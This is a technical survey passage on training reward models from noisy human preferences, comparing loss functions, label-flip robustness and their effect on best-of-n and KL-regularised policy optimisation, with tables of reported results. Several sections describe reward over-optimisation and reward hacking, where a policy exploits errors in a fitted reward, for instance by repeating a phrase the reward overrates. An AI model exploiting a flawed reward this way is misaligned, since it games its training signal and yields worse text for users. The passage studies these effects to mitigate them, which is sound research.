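Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a simpler change that keeps the logistic loss but adjusts it to the expected level of disagreement. They use Llama-3 70B to judge each pair ten times, then compute a required margin m from the split. A 10–0 split gives m = 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.8 and a 5–5 split gives 0. They subtract m from z before applying the loss, as Mohri and Zhong do with their required margin.

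The method mainly widens the score gap on pairs with clear preferences. If annotators' labels split 9 to 1 and the margin matches, the fitted gap grows from 2.20 to 2.91. With a 6 to 4 split, it grows only from 0.41 to 0.45. On an isolated pair, the majority's choice still gets the higher score.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested it on 150 pairs of replies. For each pair, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each reply. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. That increase is smaller than the sampling error of either correlation. On the other 44 pairs, the correlation stayed at 0.80.

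The margins may also not reflect how much people disagree, because ten answers from one language model show only how uncertain that model is. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges consistently pick a winner on pairs that divide human annotators. On such pairs, Llama-3 could return a 10–0 split, and the method would then strengthen a contested label as if everyone agreed with it.

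## How the fitted reward shapes the text once it is optimised

Developers use a fitted reward in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. KL-regularised optimisation trains the policy to maximise its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, while KL-regularised optimisation also uses the gaps between them, so a loss that distorts the gaps but keeps the order can harm the trained policy without affecting best-of-n sampling.

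### Order and gaps

For a given text, let F be the probability that a reply from the reference model has a reward no higher than this text's, and F⁻ the probability that it has a strictly lower one. If there are no ties, best-of-n returns the text with probability

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show. The size of the rewards doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling every reward, or passing it through any other increasing function, leaves the selected text unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that a reward model needs only to get the order right, which is correct for methods that sample and select.

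In KL-regularised optimisation, the best policy is the reference model with each text reweighted by its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A gap of g between two texts multiplies the odds of the better-scored one by exp(g/β), so the gaps matter as much as the order.

In this example, the reference model produces three texts equally often, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, so its expected quality is 1. The table shows the expected quality after optimising each of four rewards.

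| Rewards for qualities 0, 1, 2 | Best-of-4 | KL-regularised, β = 1 | KL-regularised, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (correct) | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| 0, 3, 6 (stretched evenly) | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0, 5, 5.1 (stretched unevenly) | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| 0, 2, 1 (top two swapped) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.02 |

Multiplying all reward gaps by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3. Expected quality rises, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model also rises, from 0.27 to 0.89. That is a good trade when the true reward is known, but it is risky with a fitted reward, because the policy moves towards texts on which that reward may be wrong.

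The unevenly stretched reward ranks the texts correctly, but a policy optimised on it does worse than one optimised on the correct reward. The policy avoids the worst text but barely favours the best text over the second best, and a smaller β helps only slightly. A reward that swaps the top two texts does more damage, which grows with stronger optimisation.

### What the right order guarantees

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward correctly orders every pair of texts that differ in true quality, the optimal KL-regularised policy has a higher expected true quality than the reference model, whatever the value of β. The proof assumes that there are finitely many texts, that the reference model gives each of them nonzero probability, and that at least two differ in true quality.

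The proof for DPO in their appendix also explains the result for a separate reward model. Let W = π*(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which optimisation changes a text's probability, and R the text's true quality. Then

expected quality under π* − expected quality under π_ref = Cov(R, W)

with the covariance taken over texts from the reference model. If the reward has the right order, W is larger for better texts, so the covariance is positive. With the correct reward and β = 1, the factors in the example are 0.27, 0.73 and 2.00, and the covariance is 0.58.

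Ranking the texts in the right order is sufficient but not necessary for improving on the reference model. The swapped reward also improves on it, by 0.15 at β = 1, because it still ranks the worst text last. The appendix's claim that the two are equivalent is therefore wrong.

The improvement guaranteed by the theorem can be arbitrarily small. For example, rewards of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 have the right order, but at β = 1 they raise expected quality by less than 0.001. A robust loss is also guaranteed to find the right order only with unlimited labels, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge, and only if every pair of texts has some chance of appearing in the training data. Optimisation tends to break the second condition in practice, because it moves the policy towards texts that the reference model rarely produced and annotators rarely saw.

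Training may also stop long before it reaches the optimal policy. Policy gradient methods sample replies from the policy and make the high-scoring ones more likely, so they learn slowly when the policy's typical replies all have similar rewards. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time these methods need to raise expected quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's replies.

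A policy can improve more slowly when trained with a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each reply, and the inaccurate reward in their construction has to separate some good replies clearly from the rest. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy reward with a higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another, because the variance of its rewards depends on the replies that the policy tends to produce.

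### What each loss passes on

#### Logistic loss

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, compare the three texts equally often and make no errors, the logistic loss recovers rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted rewards are 0, 0.52 and 1.04. Best-of-n is unaffected, but the expected quality of the KL-regularised policy at β = 1 falls from 1.58 to 1.33, the same as if the developer had used the correct reward with β = 1.92.

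In this example, lowering β to 0.52 fully reverses the effect of the flipped labels. No single β can do this across many prompts, because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. For a prompt with two replies, a flip rate of 0.2 acts like multiplying β by 1.7 if the preference is 60% and by 3 if it is 98%. The policy is then too cautious on the prompts where the better reply is most obvious.

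Standardising the rewards before policy training, a common step that Razin and colleagues also take, cancels the effect of shrinking all reward gaps by the same factor. It can't restore lost differences between large and small gaps.

Noise-free labels also distort the gaps between rewards. Pukdee and colleagues study preference data in which developers sample N replies, mark the best as preferred, and pair it with either the worst reply or a random one from the same batch. Under the logistic loss, randomness in the labels determines how large the fitted gap should be. These labels never contradict the true order, so the loss has no finite optimum in an unrestricted model.

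When the rejected reply is drawn independently, the loss does have a finite optimum, but the gaps between fitted rewards depend on how the data was made. The fitted reward is the logarithm of how much more often a reply appears as the best of N than in an ordinary sample. If each reply has a small probability, the best possible reply scores roughly (N − 1) log 2 above a median one. That gap is 2.1 for N = 4 and 10.4 for N = 16, even if the two replies differ only slightly in quality. Both rewards still rank replies correctly, so best-of-n would work equally well with either, but a KL-regularised policy would need very different values of β for the two.

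#### Bounded losses

With random label flips, the sigmoid loss preserves the order of preferences but not their strength. The gap between two texts' scores therefore depends on training length and any limits on the scores. In the earlier calculation, a pair with a 60% preference had a gap of 2.7 after some training and 5.2 after ten times as much. Optimisation with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the preferred text by 15 and about 180, respectively, while the correct factor for a 60% preference is 1.5. A developer who changes the number of training steps for the reward model therefore has to tune β again.

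Ties are a further risk when the scores have a cap. In the digit experiment of Nishimori and colleagues, the accuracy under the unhinged loss suggests that the digits 5 to 9 were tied at the maximum score and 0 to 4 at the minimum, though the paper doesn't report the scores. A policy optimised on such a reward would produce the digits 5 to 9 equally often if they were equally common at the start. Its average digit would rise from 4.5 to 7, short of the possible 9. Once the policy produced only those five digits, its rewards would all be equal, and a policy gradient method could not improve it further.

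#### Steep losses

On an isolated pair, the exponential loss fits only half of the true log-odds, so it acts like doubling β. The loss is dangerous when a feature is rare. Suppose an unusual phrase occurs in one training pair, where a wrong label favours the text that contains it. Without the phrase, the model would give this label a margin of −5. The phrase adds a weight w to the reward of any text it appears in, and training adds a penalty of w²/2 to the loss. The table shows the weight that minimises the penalised loss, and its effect on the odds of texts with the phrase when β = 1.

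| Loss | Weight of the phrase | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4.0 | × 55 |
| Exponential | 3.7 | × 40 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | × 2.7 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | × 1.007 |

Under a steep loss, one careless click can thus make the policy repeat a phrase constantly. Without the penalty, the squared loss would stop increasing the weight at 6, but the other three losses would keep increasing it, although the sigmoid loss would do so very slowly.

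Extreme scores harm KL-regularised optimisation much more than best-of-n sampling. If the example also includes a fourth, worthless text with a probability of 0.1% under the reference model and a mistaken reward of 10, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces that text 86% of the time, and expected quality falls to 0.23. Best-of-4 can make any text at most four times as likely, so it returns the worthless text only 0.4% of the time, and its expected quality is 1.78.

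### Over-optimisation

With the swapped reward, expected quality under best-of-n is 1.22 at n = 2 and n = 3, 1.17 at n = 4 and 1.04 at n = 8, while the expected fitted reward rises throughout. This is over-optimisation, where increasing the fitted reward beyond some point makes the text worse. It also happens under KL-regularised optimisation, where expected quality peaks near β = 1.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2023 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. They added no noise to the gold model's labels, so over-optimisation doesn't require label errors. A reward model trained on limited data still makes mistakes, and optimisation selects for texts that it overrates.

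Label errors add to the reward mistakes that a policy can exploit. If 10,000 rare phrases each occur in three training pairs, always in the worse text, then at a flip rate of 0.2 all three labels are wrong for about 0.8% of the phrases, or 80 of them. The data then contains only evidence in favour of these 80 phrases, so a flexible model trained with the logistic loss can keep raising their scores. Few replies from the reference model contain any of them, so the errors barely affect average accuracy, but a strongly optimised policy can come to use the phrases all the time. Pan and colleagues argue that policy training amplifies label errors instead of averaging them out, and this is one way that can happen.

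*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In its model, the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the reference model, trained on M comparisons, can improve expected quality by no more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has a simple interpretation. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log m). A divergence of K pays for choosing among roughly exp(K) replies, and M comparisons can contain information on at most 2M. When K is much larger than log(pM), further divergence can't bring any gain that the data supports, and it may bring over-optimisation.

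The sensible limit on divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Ten times as many labels justify raising K by about 2.3. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound set by the data by only 37%.

To test this, the study trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, using the logistic loss. For each of 128 new prompts, it drew 8,192 replies and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. It also reweighted the same replies by the exponential of the reward, which approximates the optimal KL-regularised policy. For the smallest model, a constant plus a term proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality across dataset sizes with best-of-n, and 99.1% with reweighting.

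In the runs where Bradley–Terry randomness had changed 33.6% of the labels, the fits were still 95.1% for best-of-n and 94.7% for reweighting. This is encouraging, but it concerns only the shape of the curve. The study fits the constants separately for each setting, so peak quality could be much lower with noisy labels and still follow the same law.

The noise was also benign. All replies came from one model, so many pairs were nearly equal in quality, and the altered labels were mostly in those pairs. The logistic loss is the correct loss for this randomness. Uniform flips would have reversed clear preferences too. If a model could average out uniform flips, a flip rate of 0.2 would be like dividing M by 2.8, which lowers the bound by only about 4% at 300,000 comparisons. A model that memorises flipped labels would lose more. Finding the best n also required the gold reward, which developers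 working with human preferences don't have.

### Extreme rewards and the sum-to-zero penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the size of the rewards. A reward model scores a text by multiplying the language model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers, by a vector of weights. They found that the length of the weight vector stayed close to 1 during training, and that the logistic loss widened the gaps between rewards by making the representations further apart and more variable. They call the result "over-optimisation", meaning that the reward model fits its training data ever better without improving on new texts.

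Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds the squared average reward of each training batch to the loss:

logistic loss + λ × (average reward of all texts in the batch)²

BSR restrains the overall level of the rewards and, since batches vary, the differences in average reward between prompts. Hong and colleagues say it penalises rewards with extreme magnitudes, but the formula doesn't do so directly, since a pair with rewards of 100 and −100 has an average of zero and no penalty. The gradient they print, which is proportional to each text's own reward, belongs to a different penalty, the sum of the squared rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the best-of-n choice nor the optimal KL-regularised policy, so any benefit of BSR for the text must come indirectly, through the representations that all prompts share.

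Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs, using another reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the true preferences. The models trained with BSR agreed best with ArmoRM on new prompts, on replies from new models, and on both together. Compared with the plain logistic loss, a variant that pushes rewards further from zero did worse, while the hinge loss, which stops widening gaps beyond a fixed margin, sometimes did better. These results support the view that letting reward gaps grow without limit does harm, even when no labels are flipped.

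They then optimised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the reward models. ArmoRM's score for the policy's text levelled off in the second half of training with the logistic-loss reward model, but continued to rise with the BSR one.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 8.4% to 9.0%, a relative gain that the abstract of the conference version gives as 7%. But the policy's replies became much shorter, at 1,337 instead of 2,180 on the benchmark's length measure. At the value of λ used for policy training, accuracy on the hardest pairs of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 47.8% to 52.1%, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

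*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) limits reward gaps more directly by adding a KL penalty towards a prior to its loss. The optimal gap for each pair is then finite even if every label agrees. The paper says the penalty is guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation, by which it means predicted preferences that approach 100%. Label smoothing also keeps the optimal gap finite. A policy can still exploit a reward with finite gaps if the reward ranks responses in the wrong order.

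### Reshaping the reward before optimisation

Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged and transform its output. Shen and colleagues, for example, subtract the reward of baseline replies to the same prompt. Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't by itself change the optimal policy, though it can make training more stable. A nonlinear transformation changes the gaps between the rewards of different replies, and therefore the optimal policy.

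Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a sigmoid. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), replaces the reward r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reply from the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new reply to the reference reply. It is steepest when the two are equally good, as they typically are at the start of training, and it flattens as the policy improves.

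PAR removes most of the damage in the example with the worthless fourth text. With a reference reward of 1 and β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces the worthless text 0.8% of the time instead of 86%, and expected quality is 1.62 instead of 0.23. These settings keep the effect of the gaps between the three ordinary texts close to what it was originally. The worthless text still has the highest reward, because a sigmoid preserves order. PAR therefore makes no difference to best-of-n, and it can't correct the ranking of two texts with ordinary scores if the reward model has swapped them.

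Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback prompts with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against the model before PPO, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
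| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Fu and colleagues removed noisy examples from the data before training the reward model, but the policy still collapsed when the reward was left unchanged. They conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly before levelling off. The evidence for that shape is weaker than the evidence for a bound, because linear rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid. The clipping result shows that a bound alone isn't enough. This may be because the clipping range follows the running mean, so it can move upwards as the policy exploits the reward model.

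Part of PAR's advantage may come from stronger regularisation. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so using PAR with an unchanged KL penalty has an effect like raising the penalty coefficient β at least fourfold. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues kept the reward unshaped and raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, which also improved the win rate.

Bounding the reward restrains the optimal policy only if the penalty β is not too small. With rewards between 0 and 1, optimisation can multiply the odds between two texts by at most exp(1/β), which is 148 for β = 0.2 but about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. When β is that low, any benefit from PAR must come from its effect on training rather than on the optimal policy. Fu and colleagues think PAR mainly stabilises the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that large rewards can destabilise. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with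 GRPO, which has no critic.

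## Measured effects of the loss on text quality

Several groups have trained language models with different losses on the same preference data and compared the resulting text. The robust losses usually do better, but it is harder to establish why. The loss affects both how a policy responds to wrong labels and how far it moves from the reference model, and either can change a win rate.

### The sigmoid and ramp losses against DPO

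Nishimori and colleagues drew 20,000 training pairs each from HH and UltraFeedback and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on the chosen replies, then trained it for one pass over the pairs with each of six losses. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's reply or a reference reply was more helpful on 1,024 other prompts. The label smoothing and robust DPO runs used the true flip rate, and the ROPO runs used ROPO's loss without its filtering. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

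| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
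| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% of labels flipped does slightly better than DPO on the original labels. Robust DPO does no better than DPO, even though it is given the flip rate. The cancellation theorem applies equally to the ramp and sigmoid losses because both are symmetric, but on HH the ramp loss only matches DPO when 40% of labels are flipped.

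More than half of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO at 40% flipped labels is already present when no labels are flipped. On UltraFeedback, the lead is 3.0 percentage points with no flips and 5.2 with 40% flipped. On HH, it grows from 1.3 to 2.5 points. The flips therefore add only 1 to 2 points to the lead, far less than in the digit experiment.

The flips also reduce quality less than one might expect. At a flip rate of 40%, 20,000 labels are equivalent to about 800 clean ones, yet DPO loses only about 5 points on either dataset. Much of a policy's quality must come from the instruction-tuned starting model. The results do not include that model's win rate, so it is unclear what share of DPO's gain the flips removed.

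When the flip rate is zero, label smoothing and robust DPO both reduce to ordinary DPO, so three rows of the table report the same loss. Their win rates differ by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that a lead of 3 points is not due to sampling. This is weaker evidence about variation between training runs, because three runs with the same data order would produce nearly the same policy. The significance tests have the same weakness. Nishimori and colleagues used ten random seeds, but only to generate replies, so the tests compare particular trained policies rather than the losses themselves.

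These figures come from the 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Nishimori and colleagues claim "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high. That is a fair description of the preprint's results, since ROPO's loss is often statistically tied with the best method.

### Why the sigmoid loss leads without flips

HH and UltraFeedback already contain some wrong labels, which could explain the lead when no flips are added. If so, the lead should be larger on HH, which seems to be much noisier, but it is smaller. This is partly because the win rate of 84.5% on HH leaves less room for improvement than the 60.3% on UltraFeedback. But even in log-odds, which account for this difference, the lead is no larger on HH (0.10) than on UltraFeedback (0.13).

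The other candidate is how strongly each loss restrains the policy. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss, but the same β does not restrain the policy equally under every loss. In the expansion by Tang and colleagues, the ratio |f″(0) / f′(0)| measures how strongly a loss holds the policy near the reference model at the start of training. Any smooth symmetric loss has a second derivative of zero at a margin of zero, so by this measure it does not restrain the policy at all. The table compares the ratio, calculated from each loss's formula, with the win rate on UltraFeedback at a flip rate of 40%.

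| Loss | Restraint at zero margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 2.5 | 54.4% |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.5 | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 0.1 | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 0.06 | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 0 | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 60.7% |

Losses that restrain the policy less have higher win rates, and robust DPO is the only clear exception. Training lasted only about 625 steps, so a looser restraint may simply have let the policy learn more in that time. If so, DPO with a smaller β might have closed part of the gap.

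Robust DPO's restraint is close to that of ROPO's loss but its win rate is not, which would count against this explanation if the robust DPO result were reliable. But the formula for robust DPO in the preprint's appendix has a minus sign where there should be a plus. As printed, the loss is label smoothing multiplied by a constant, with a ratio of 2.5, and would fit the pattern. The printed formula for label smoothing is also wrong. With no flips, it would train the policy against every label, which the results rule out, so both errors may be in the write-up and not in the code. The sample code for the ramp loss is also twice as steep as the formula, which amounts to doubling β for that loss.

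### Comparing losses across values of β

Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying β along with the loss. They trained summarisation policies with six losses: exponential, squared, squared hinge, logistic, hinge and Savage. They list the Savage loss as convex, but it is the bounded loss (1 − σ(z))², so the comparison covers every kind of tail.

Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true standard to compare each policy's summaries with those of a fixed opponent. For each loss and each β, they trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps. Win rates rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell as over-optimisation set in. All six losses followed nearly the same curve and peaked at similar quality and KL divergence. The exponential loss was slightly ahead, possibly by chance.

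The losses differed in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared loss and squared hinge and about 10 for most of the others. Comparing all six at a single β would have shown differences that tuning removes. The restraint ratio is only a rough guide, since it is 1 for both the squared and the exponential loss, but the best β was about ten times as large for the exponential loss. The squared loss penalizes large positive margins, which the ratio does not capture because it is calculated at a margin of zero.

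In a second test, Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. All the losses did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again about equal.

This is good evidence that the shape of the tail makes little difference to summaries when the labels have only their ordinary noise and β suits the loss. Tang and colleagues did not flip any labels, so their results don't show what happens at high flip rates. The sigmoid loss's growing lead in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues could still come from its tail or its symmetry. Sweeping β at each flip rate would show how much of the lead comes from these properties.

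### Hölder-DPO and the removal of flagged labels

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on three kinds of text, with β = 0.1 and γ = 2 as the defaults for all three. On film reviews, in a set-up much like that of Chowdhury and colleagues, Hölder-DPO had the highest mean reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. At 40%, its mean reward was 0.942 with the default γ, and ranged from 0.898 at γ = 1 to 0.956 at γ = 6. Hölder-DPO kept improving after the other methods levelled off early in training.

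The task suits Hölder-DPO because Fujisawa and colleagues removed every pair whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. Without close pairs, a flipped label usually contradicts a clear preference, as the tail contamination assumption requires. The baselines are also weaker than in earlier work. Chowdhury and colleagues reported a mean reward of 0.99 for robust DPO with the same model, number of pairs and flip rate, but in the newer comparison it scored below Hölder-DPO's 0.942. Differences in implementation can evidently affect the reward as much as the choice between two robust losses.

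The dialogue experiments used Golden HH, an edited version of HH in which GPT-4's replies replace poor ones. It has 42,500 training examples. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters). With Phi-2, it was the only method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen replies more than half of the time. It also identified the flipped labels almost perfectly, but a model can probably recognise GPT-4's text by its style, which would make nearly every flip in this dataset obvious.

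The largest models in these tests were Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B, trained on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped. To save memory, Fujisawa and colleagues compressed the models and trained only small matrices added to them. The table shows the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
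| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Both methods that outperform DPO are redescending, so the result agrees with Nishimori and colleagues' finding that bounded losses do better than the logistic loss at a flip rate of 40%. It also has the same weakness, because Hölder-DPO is symmetric at γ = 2 and therefore, at a fixed β, restrains the policy less than DPO does at the start.

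In what may be the most useful experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2 with Hölder-DPO on the original HH data, without artificial flips. They then removed the roughly 25% of labels that Hölder-DPO flagged as wrong and retrained on the rest with several methods. Win rates rose for every method, and both DPO and Dr. DPO on the filtered data did better than Hölder-DPO on the unfiltered data. On this evidence, a developer gains more by using the robust loss to find suspect labels than by using it to train the final policy.

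Higher win rates don't prove that the flagged labels were errors. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of them and found many harmful requests where both replies supplied the information, so neither was a good choice. Removing such pairs may help because it removes a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, even if each annotator followed the instructions. The filter may also work without Hölder-DPO. The fair control is to remove the same number of labels using a model trained with plain DPO.

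### Reward models trained separately

Best-of-n sampling tests the loss more cleanly because the policy stays fixed and there is no β. Any difference in text quality must therefore come from what the reward models learned.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, ran such a test with a loss of the form

−log[(exp(z) + a) / (exp(z) + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

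Apart from a constant, this is the mixture loss behind FA-DPO, with the same flip rate ε for every pair. There is a proof that overestimating ε does no harm, unlike with robust DPO, but it assumes that every true preference is certain. If the true preference is 90%, overestimating ε makes the fitted reward gap too large, possibly infinite, but doesn't change its sign. This is harmless for best-of-n but not for KL-regularised optimisation.

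The reward models were based on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B and trained on the helpfulness part of HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. A fine-tuned model wrote 20 replies to each prompt, the reward model chose one, and GPT-5 compared it with the fine-tuned model's default reply. A win rate of 50% means that choosing by reward is no better than using the default reply. The table shows results averaged over the two models and two datasets.

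| Loss of the reward model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Unbiased correction, as in robust DPO | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Mixture loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

At a flip rate of 40%, the advantage over random choice fell by more than half with the logistic loss and by less than a third with the mixture loss. The lowest win rate was 43.9%, for Qwen on HH with the logistic loss, which means the reply with the highest reward was usually worse than the default one. The mixture loss achieved 58.2% in the same setting. Rescaling the mixture loss to have the same maximum gradient as the logistic loss gave similar averages (78.9%, 76.0% and 69.3%), so the size of the training steps does not explain its higher win rates.

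Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the mixture loss to train policies directly, with the same data, base models and judge, so the two uses of the loss can be compared. The table shows each bounded loss's lead over the logistic loss in percentage points, and includes the results of Nishimori and colleagues.

| Comparison with the logistic loss | Lead, no added flips | Lead, 40% flipped | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
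| Mixture loss, reward model and best-of-20 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| Mixture loss, policy trained directly | 9.6 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Sigmoid loss, policy trained directly, UltraFeedback | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid loss, policy trained directly, HH | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Flipping labels increases the mixture loss's lead by a similar amount whether the loss trains a reward model or a policy directly, which suggests that the increase reflects resistance to flipped labels. Without flips, the lead is four times as large when the loss trains a policy directly. Better ranking is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because the reward models learned from the same pairs. A more likely reason is how the loss moves the policy away from the reference model.

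The results for IPO also suggest that Wang, Liu and colleagues' DPO runs were far from the best that DPO can do, although they say that they searched for the best hyperparameter for each baseline. IPO's squared loss has a steep tail, which should make it more vulnerable to wrong labels than DPO. But with Llama on TL;DR and no flips, IPO had a win rate of 86.5% and DPO only 72.2%. Tang and colleagues found no such difference on summaries when each loss had a suitable β.

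The results also vary in ways that flipped labels cannot explain. With Llama on HH, flipping 20% of the labels raised IPO's win rate from 85.6% to 89.3%. On UltraFeedback without flips, the unbiased correction scored 5 points below the logistic loss with Llama-3.1-8B and 10 points above it with Qwen-3-8B. The mixture loss scored above the logistic loss with both models, by 4 and 10 points. UltraFeedback seems to contain few random errors, so they are unlikely to explain a lead of 10 points. Differences of 3 or 4 points in any one cell therefore mean little, but the growing lead over the logistic loss appears in all four combinations of model and dataset.

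### Scoring each text separately

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, changed the structure of the objective instead of its tail. In their alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss, a classifier looks at one text at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds then serve as the reward:

Bradley–Terry loss: −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

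classification loss: −log σ(r(winner)) − log σ(−r(loser))

If all opponents come from the same pool, the classification loss gives each text a score equal to the log-odds that it beats a random member of the pool, so it ranks texts by their share of wins. Uniform label flips therefore don't change the ranking, as with the squared loss, even though the classification loss has a linear tail.

Sun and colleagues trained small networks as reward models on embeddings of texts from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model labelled 40,000 pairs from the helpfulness or harmlessness part of HH. Across six noise levels, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. A label was correct with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the gap in true reward and k sets the annotator's reliability, so errors were more common on close pairs. Each trained network then chose the best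 of 500 replies, and the existing reward model scored the chosen reply.

The Bradley–Terry models chose better text when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers did better, and their results fell more slowly as the error rate rose. When k was 1, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Each comparison used five random seeds.

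The Bradley–Terry model assumes exactly this kind of noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley–Terry loss would recover the true reward multiplied by k, and the order would be perfect. Its disadvantage in choosing text must therefore come from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. The experiment doesn't compare tails, since both objectives use the logistic function.

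Sun and colleagues found another improvement that does not require changing the loss. When the annotating model compared replies to different prompts, the resulting reward models chose better text than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was greatest when the replies to each prompt were similar in quality. Most annotation errors occur when comparing replies of similar quality, so avoiding such pairs makes the labels more reliable. It is unclear whether human annotators could compare replies to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about taxes, as consistently as a reward model does.

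### Benchmark scores under corrupted labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a reward model's accuracy under two kinds of corruption, without generating any text. Its loss uses labels on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better, and the reward gaps that separate each level from the next are learned during training. The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on HelpSteer2. The table shows its accuracy on two benchmarks.

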